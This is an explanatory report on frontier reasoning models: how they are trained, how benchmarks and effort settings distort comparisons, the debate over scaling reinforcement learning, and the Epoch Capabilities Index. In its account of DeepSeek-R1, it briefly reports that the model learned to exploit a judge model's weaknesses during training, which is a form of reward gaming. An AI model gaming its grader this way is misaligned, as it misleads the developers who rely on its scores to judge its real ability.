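# Tracking frontier reasoning models: how fast they improve and what that implies for near-term forecasts

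## Reasoning models, releases and the terms used to compare them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024, and the leading AI companies now build their best systems this way. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's business customers, found that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

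New models come out every few weeks. Researchers run them on the same tests, fit trends to the results and extend those trends to forecast how AI will affect research, work and the economy over the next few years. These forecasts can be wrong because of errors in measurement or in extrapolation, and readers need a few terms to tell the two apart.

### Training in two stages

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. The usual penalty is the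 negative logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is 2.3 if the model gave the right token a 10% chance and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. To reduce the average penalty over trillions of tokens, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to calculate, because all of these help predict the next token.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers usually train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then move to the second main stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the software changes the weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

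The most useful tasks for training reasoning models are verifiable ones, where a program can quickly check success, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Suppose the model writes sixteen chains of steps for one maths problem, and five reach the right answer. Training then makes the tokens in those five more probable and the tokens in the other eleven less probable, without anyone having to write a correct chain by hand. Over many thousands of problems, behaviours that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach, become more common.

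In November 2026, Elon Musk described Grok 4.8, a model his company SpaceXAI was working on, moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. "Training (aka pre-training) is done," he wrote on X, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He said the model's test results were starting to climb but published no scores. The timing of pretraining also strongly affects when new models come out. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its safety and security measures first.

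Developers keep most details of how they build their models secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore have to test the finished model to find out how much better it is.

### What a release contains

Companies release models in families, usually with tiers that trade ability against speed and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Version numbers show the order of releases within a tier, but they don't reliably show which model is stronger across tiers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, has a higher number than Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable is the stronger tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places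 Opus 5.5 level with the older Fable 5.1 on most work.

The same model can also perform quite differently from one request to the next, because the user chooses how long it may reason. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, and the effort setting controls it. Claude Fable 5 has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher effort generally means more reasoning steps and therefore more tokens, and developers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) therefore plots the model's results as a curve over effort settings, with cost per task on some charts. Users may not be able to turn reasoning off on the newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, notes that they cannot do so on Fable 5.2.

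Developers normally publish a system card with a major release, a long document that reports their tests of the model's abilities and safety. The announcement is shorter and closer to advertising. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the headline results in the announcement and the full evaluation in the system card.

A model can have more than one release date. Under limited access, only users selected by the developer can use it; under general access, anyone can, though often only by paying. On 28 October 2026 Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced what he called Google's strongest model. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity defenders got it first, while Google continued testing its safeguards. General access came thirteen days later, with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).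 Anthropic splits access permanently. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anyone plotting progress against time has to choose which date to use, and when doubling times are a few months, a difference of a couple of weeks has a small but real effect.

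### The flagships of December 2026

A flagship is a developer's most capable generally announced model on a given date. Three American companies replaced their flagships within ten days in November. TecAdmin collected the dates and prices below from the companies' own pages.

| Developer | Flagship | General access | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Other current models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
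| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8 / $40 | Mythos 5.2 (vetted organisations), Opus 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | $4 / $20 from 1 December | Neon (middle tier), Hydrogen (fast and cheap) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol |

General access to GPT-6.2 covered developers and paying customers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

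The Google row involves a judgement, because Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Carbon the company's most powerful model, but Neon, which Google sells as the tier below, scores slightly higher on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models. Anthropic's strongest public model is Fable 5.2, but the company still recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. Some experienced users also prefer Opus 5.5 to other companies' models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his weekly newsletter *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful in several ways than its predecessor, and he mostly kept to Opus 5.5.

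These three are ahead of Meta (Muse Wonder), SpaceXAI (the Grok series) and several Chinese developers, including Alibaba (Qwen4-Max), Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash). Dario Amodei, who has a stake in the comparison as Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months, and that the gap between the leading American companies is often only a few months.

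The word "frontier" has two uses. Companies call almost any new top model a frontier model. In trend charts, the frontier is the best result any model has achieved up to a given date, so a new flagship that falls short of the record does not change it.

### Benchmarks, and what can distort them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Agents' Last Exam, for example, gives models 122 multi-step professional tasks. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark on which one invented citation reduces a submission's score to zero, while Agents' Last Exam includes a measure that gives partial credit. A model that is nearly right most of the time would score well with partial credit but poorly under the legal benchmark's rule.

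A harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Zvi relayed a small example, DatingAppBench, in which five models wrote messages to real people on dating apps, and a shared harness kept the timing of replies identical so that speed could not give one model an edge. In a coding test, the same model will score higher with a harness that lets it run its program and fix the errors than with one that accepts only its first draft.

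Effort settings cause a similar problem. Anthropic's published comparison on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Opus 5.5 at xhigh effort and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) rightly observed that the result cannot establish which system is better overall. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at xhigh with Fable 5.2 at max. The scores also covered different sets of tasks. Astra's covered all 122 and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points at about 5% of the cost. Astra's lower effort setting makes the lead, if anything, more impressive, but it weakens the cost claim because Fable is most expensive at max.

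A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If three successive flagships answer 97, 98 and 98 out of 100 questions correctly, the remaining differences may come from badly written questions. Zvi argues that scores on a fixed benchmark normally follow an S-shaped curve because its easy and hard questions usually differ less in difficulty than the designers think. The score barely moves while models are too weak for nearly all the questions, rises quickly once they reach the narrow range of difficulty where most of the questions lie, and flattens near the maximum. The score can therefore speed up or level off even if models are improving at a steady rate. He adds that a test with a much wider range of difficulty could in principle avoid this, but that almost nobody has built one.

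Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so a maths problem whose solution appeared online in 2025 may test recall as much as skill. Benchmark designers respond by keeping questions private or writing new ones, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check.

### Who produces the scores

Most of the figures that circulate on release day come from the developers, who know their models best and can test them before anyone else, but are also selling them. A developer chooses which benchmarks to show and at which settings, and sometimes builds the benchmark too, as OpenAI did with LifeVal, its test of everyday tasks. These choices don't make the figures false, and Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 included a benchmark on which Gemini 4 Carbon did better. But the average published comparison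 probably flatters the company that published it.

Independent evaluators have less commercial interest in the results than developers do, and their reputation depends on accuracy. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, as did Frontier Design, another outside evaluator. But evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model early, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

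Aggregators combine or collect results so that many models appear on one scale. Artificial Analysis and the research organisation Epoch AI both publish such an index. Aggregators benefit from covering every release quickly and from having a single ranking to show, which may encourage readers to take small gaps too seriously. They are still useful for checking developers' claims. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported both Google's claim that Neon cost 32% less per task than Carbon at its default setting and Artificial Analysis's estimate of about 17%. The two figures could both be right if they were based on different tasks or effort settings.

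Arena, another widely cited ranking, is based on votes rather than an answer key. Users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the last full week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general list and Fable 5.2 came eighth, one place below the much older Claude Opus 4.6 and within the margin of error. Fable 5.2 came first on the web development list. The Chinese news site cautions that the votes record taste rather than ability. The near-tie with Opus 4.6 also suggests this, since ordinary conversation may be too easy to show what the newer model adds.

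Even a sound benchmark score is a limited guide to how models are used. OpenAI's study of its business customers grouped one benchmark's tasks by department and tested whether departments where the new model had improved most also shifted most towards frontier models. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, so improvement accounted for about 12% of the variation in that shift.

### From doubling times to yearly factors

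Forecasters often summarise a trend by its doubling time. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at Q and doubles every d days, it reaches Q × 2^(t/d) after t days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

If the doubling time d is 207 days, a year contains 365/207 = 1.76 doublings, so the yearly growth factor is 2^1.76, or about 3.4. If d is 89 days, a year contains 4.1 doublings and the yearly factor is about 17. The two-year factor is the square of the yearly factor.

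| Doubling time | Factor after one year | Factor after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 2 | 4 |
| 207 days | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| 120 days | 8.2 | 68 |
| 100 days | 12.5 | 158 |
| 89 days | 17 | 295 |

If AI systems can today complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, in two years they would reach 11.5-hour tasks on the slower trend (about a day and a half of work) and 295-hour tasks on the faster one (more than seven working weeks). A 2.3-fold difference in doubling time thus produces a 26-fold difference in the forecast. Even shortening the doubling time from 120 days to 100 more than doubles the two-year result.

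This makes forecasts very sensitive to measurement errors. If a quantity rises from 10 to 40 in 200 days, it has doubled twice, so d is 100 days and the two-year factor is 158. If a flaw in the test had inflated the last reading and the true value was 30, d would be 126 days and the two-year factor would be 55. A single reading that is a third too high therefore nearly triples the forecast. A longer series with more models reduces the effect of such errors, but it also gives weight to older data, when the pace may have been different.

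The formula also assumes that d stays constant, and it only suits quantities that have room to keep doubling, such as revenue or the length of the tasks a model completes. A benchmark score of 60%, for example, cannot double because the maximum is 100%.

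## From o1 to o3: what training models to reason changed

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. One of the tests was AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school maths students in the United States. GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on average and o1-preview 45%. OpenAI also reported 74% for the finished o1, which it released that December.

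Users could get earlier models to write out their steps by asking for them. OpenAI trained o1 on its own chains of steps with reinforcement learning, and reported that the model learned to spot its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that weren't working. The company didn't publish the training method, and it showed users a summary of the chain instead of the chain itself, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

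The gains were uneven. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, o1 scored 91% against GPT-4o's 88%. Human trainers who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks.

### The o3 preview and its cost

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. The result that drew most attention was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and memorised facts help little. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT models' scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024.

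ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. It used two settings, which differed in how many times the model attempted each puzzle.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 | $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The costs for o3 are less certain, because it had no price yet and ARC Prize multiplied its token count by another model's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original figure of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens, the price of o1. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price of $600 in March 2025 and to o3-pro's price of $80 in December 2025. At these three prices, the cheaper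 setting costs $20, $201 and $27 per puzzle, respectively. The more expensive setting costs roughly 170 times as much, whichever price is used.

OpenAI had also trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't say how much that helped. A combination of low-compute programs from a public competition had reached 81% on another private set, so narrower methods could solve part of the benchmark. Chollet still considered o3 a breakthrough in handling unfamiliar tasks, but not human-level general intelligence, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

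### How DeepSeek trained R1

Chollet could only guess how o3 worked. He suspected that it searched through many chains of steps while a second model judged them, and he thought the method relied on chains written by human experts. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a simpler method could reach roughly o1's level. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and no human-written chains.

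At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded correct results and also gave a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The software then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Each update made an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Two other terms kept these updates small and stopped the model from drifting too far from a recent version of itself. DeepSeek trained the model this way for 10,400 steps.

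Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving the format reward aside. If five of the 16 answers are right, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.5 and each wrong one about −0.7. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and these must get harder as the model improves.

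R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, although nothing in the reward favours long chains. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain gives it more computation, and the text it has already written serves as working memory. The habits that training reinforces, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, also make answers longer. At one point R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more when re-examining a step. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. Over the whole run, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common result from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

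Reinforcement learning probably developed these abilities from what the models had already learned in pretraining. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of maths and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out.

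R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain. So for the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand example chains, more supervised training and a final round of reinforcement learning that included general requests. These changes mainly improved instruction following and writing. R1's AIME score was two points higher than R1-Zero's, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was four points lower. DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to download.

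| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 50.6% | 808 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 73.3% | 1,258 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% | 1,673 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek each tested their own models, so the differences between o1 and R1 mean less than the distance of both from GPT-4o.

The method was harder to apply to tasks that aren't verifiable, such as writing. When DeepSeek used another model as the judge, longer training taught R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so DeepSeek limited training with a judge to the last 400 steps. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved little at those tasks.

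### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reported that the company had used about ten times more computation than before, both in training and while the model answered, and that performance was still rising. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or edit an image while reasoning. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, nearly saturating the exam.

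OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this model was different from the December preview. The Decoder reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 took special training and thousands of dollars per puzzle. Plotting that score as the level of AI available in December 2024 would have put the trend well ahead of what customers could use four months later.

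### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of computation

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Both had a logarithmic horizontal axis, and on each the points lay close to a straight line. This means accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is the compute and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase.

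A simple example produces the same straight line when reasoning tokens are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 20 need fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning, another 30 need between 1,000 and 10,000, and another 30 need between 10,000 and 100,000. A model limited to 1,000 tokens then scores 20%, one limited to 10,000 scores 50%, and one limited to 100,000 scores 80%. Each gain of 30 points takes ten times as many tokens. Repeated attempts work in a similar way, since a problem the model solves one time in ten takes about ten attempts, and one it solves one time in a thousand takes about a thousand. The line stays straight only while each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. Near the top of the scale, few problems remain and the curve flattens. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview gained 12 points from about 170 times more computation,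 or roughly five points per tenfold increase.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that 100 times more test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. This fits a later OpenAI chart that extended the curve to o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

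The slope may be shallower partly because the model learns so little from each answer. In pretraining it learns from predicting every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get only one score for a chain of thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that, for the same computation, reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining.

### The gain that comes once

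The jump from GPT-4o to o3 combines two kinds of progress. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats the step to o1 as a major algorithmic innovation, because OpenAI achieved it without much more training computation. A developer can take that step only once. After its models have learned to use long chains of thought, further gains have to come from longer chains, more reinforcement learning or better methods.

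Ord (2025) tried to break down the gain from the first step. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which wasn't a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic had probably built from it. With answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. But it could also make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer, and Ord attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to these longer chains. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly taught models to use extra computation, which users then have to pay for on every request.

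The later releases are a better guide to continuing growth. Ord found that o3, which was trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 then matched o3's scores with about a third of o3's tokens. He takes this as a sign of another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount it used.

### How long tenfold increases could continue

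In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* examined how long developers could keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 with ten times as much reinforcement learning. At that pace, it would increase a thousandfold in a year, while the total computation behind the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does.

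The date of that crossover depends on how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations on reinforcement learning for R1, at a cost of around $1 million, or about 20% of the base model's pretraining. The largest training runs by any company exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many. Closing that gap would take a little over two tenfold increases. If each took three to five months, developers would close it in seven to eleven months, so Epoch expected the slowdown to begin within about a year.

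Epoch acknowledged that it had no figure for o1 itself and that R1 might be a poor stand-in. It also noted that developers could run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips. Progress could also continue after growth in computation slowed, if most of that progress had come from better data and algorithms.

Ord's paper, from November 2025, turns the same idea into costs. If pretraining takes 100 units of computation, successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning look like this:

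| Reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that each row brings the same benefit, equal to about three times more test-time compute. The first increases took little extra compute. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 that would take little extra compute. He estimated that developers would need a million times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining.

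### Epoch and Ord on the cost of answering

Progress hadn't visibly slowed by the spring of 2026. That April, Denain and Barry, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found strong evidence on three of four capability measures that progress had sped up, which they attributed to reasoning models. Ord hadn't predicted an immediate slowdown. In a February forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord estimated that developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

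By then the debate had shifted to the cost of using the models. A company trains a model once but pays for test-time compute on every request. Ord worries that if each advance needs several times more tokens, the best performance will become too expensive for most work.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs and that new abilities can be expensive at first, but argues that they don't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that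 rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

Epoch also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure because he read it from a few points on poorly labeled charts. Epoch cites a study in which a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope would remove the whole disadvantage Ord found, although the study used far less computation than o1 or o3.

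The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Ord mostly describes what the newest capability costs when it arrives, while Epoch describes what the same capability costs later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models and that the price of any given score fell remarkably fast. Epoch has the better evidence on whether costs persist, though it concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Ord's point matters more for forecasts about the frontier, because a developer setting a record this year has to pay this year's prices. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also expects that a chip shortage would raise the price of the best models, even as cheaper ones caught up.

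Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a distinction that neither side had made clearly. A model uses more tokens on an eight-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person would need more hours. If a person costs $100 an hour and the model's bill rises from $5 for the one-hour task to $40 for the eight-hour task, the model still costs 5% as much as the person, which is sustainable. If the bill rises to $400 instead, the model has lost most of its price advantage. Redwood thinks most recent progress is closer to the first case. Ord has since asked the related question of whether AI gains as much from ten times more tokens as a person does from ten times more time.

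### Whether the faster pace can last

Epoch's capability index and METR's measure of task length have both risen faster since 2024, but the trend lines don't show whether that pace is temporary. Suppose developers increased reinforcement learning tenfold every four months and each increase added the same number of points. The chart would show a steady, faster trend until developers couldn't afford the next increase, and a line fitted to it would give no warning of the slowdown.

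The early history makes some slowing likely, because reinforcement learning can't keep growing a thousandfold a year within budgets that grow fourfold. It is a much weaker guide to how large the slowing would be. Better algorithms and better training problems could make up part of the loss, and outsiders can't check how close the companies are to the limit, because the companies don't publish how they divide their computation. Ord expects the contribution of extra computation to fall by about half.

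He also argues that benchmarks are a weaker guide to other abilities than they used to be, because companies concentrate their training on tasks that a program can check. Progress on maths and coding tests could therefore continue at its current pace while progress on work that is harder to check falls behind.

Comparing models at equal cost would give a more useful warning than tracking record scores. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 beat o1 when both took the same time and cost the same. If new flagship models began to beat their predecessors only at a higher cost per answer, Ord's account would look much stronger.

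## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

Much of the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI built the index because most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. Researchers then move to a harder test, and it is hard to compare a model that scores 60% on the new test with one that scored 95% on the old one.

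A benchmark can also be so hard that it doesn't separate models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. A series from 2023 to 2026 therefore has to combine several benchmarks.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Models that took only one of the two can then go on a common scale. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

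expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is high if its questions are all about equally difficult. The score then climbs from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

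When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Suppose two models have taken the same two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

The easy benchmark defines the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)) gives α(C − D). On the easy benchmark, model A's 73% therefore gives a capability of 1, and model B's 88% gives a capability of 2. On the hard benchmark, model B's 50% gives 0, so the difficulty equals B's capability, 2. Model A's 12% gives −2, and A's capability is one unit below the difficulty, so the slope is 2.

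We can now place a third model on the scale even if it was tested only on the hard benchmark. If it scores 73%, then 2 × (C − 2) = 1, so its capability is 2.5. Raw percentages are misleading because the same one-unit difference in capability between models A and B produces a gap of 15 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Real scores don't fit the curves exactly, so their software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It also applies a mild penalty to large values, which keeps a few odd results from producing extreme estimates.

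Benchmark results alone can't fix the scale. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% better than one that scores 130.

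By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks. Anthropic also keeps an internal version, AECI, based mostly on its own benchmarks. AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

Epoch AI published a table of scores using data from 1 September 2026. These are some of the models that set a record when they came out:

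| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

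Between March 2023 and September 2026, 18 models held the record. Records lasted a median of 49 days, ranging from 16 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 352 days for GPT-4. The lead passed between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company typically kept it for 84 days. By 1 September, Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come within about 1.5 points of its score.

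Many of these leads are too small to be certain. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the interval around each score is about six points wide. The scores are stronger evidence that the leading companies are close together than that any particular ranking is correct.

The same table gives the gain from one OpenAI flagship to the next:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain | Days since previous | Gain per year at that pace |
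|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 3.3 | 126 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | 3.2 | 84 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 49 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 2.4 | 77 | 11.3 |

The apparent acceleration from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in the last column is weak evidence of a real change, and so is its apparent end with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are two or three points, and the interval around GPT-5.5's score alone is five points wide. Errors partly cancel when two models are tested on the same benchmarks, but probably not enough to make rates over 49 or 77 days reliable.

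The measured pace also depends on the choice of product. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models, which use more computation per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. The Pro line gained 11.4 points in 198 days, a pace of 21 points a year. The standard models gained about 12 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, over much the same months.

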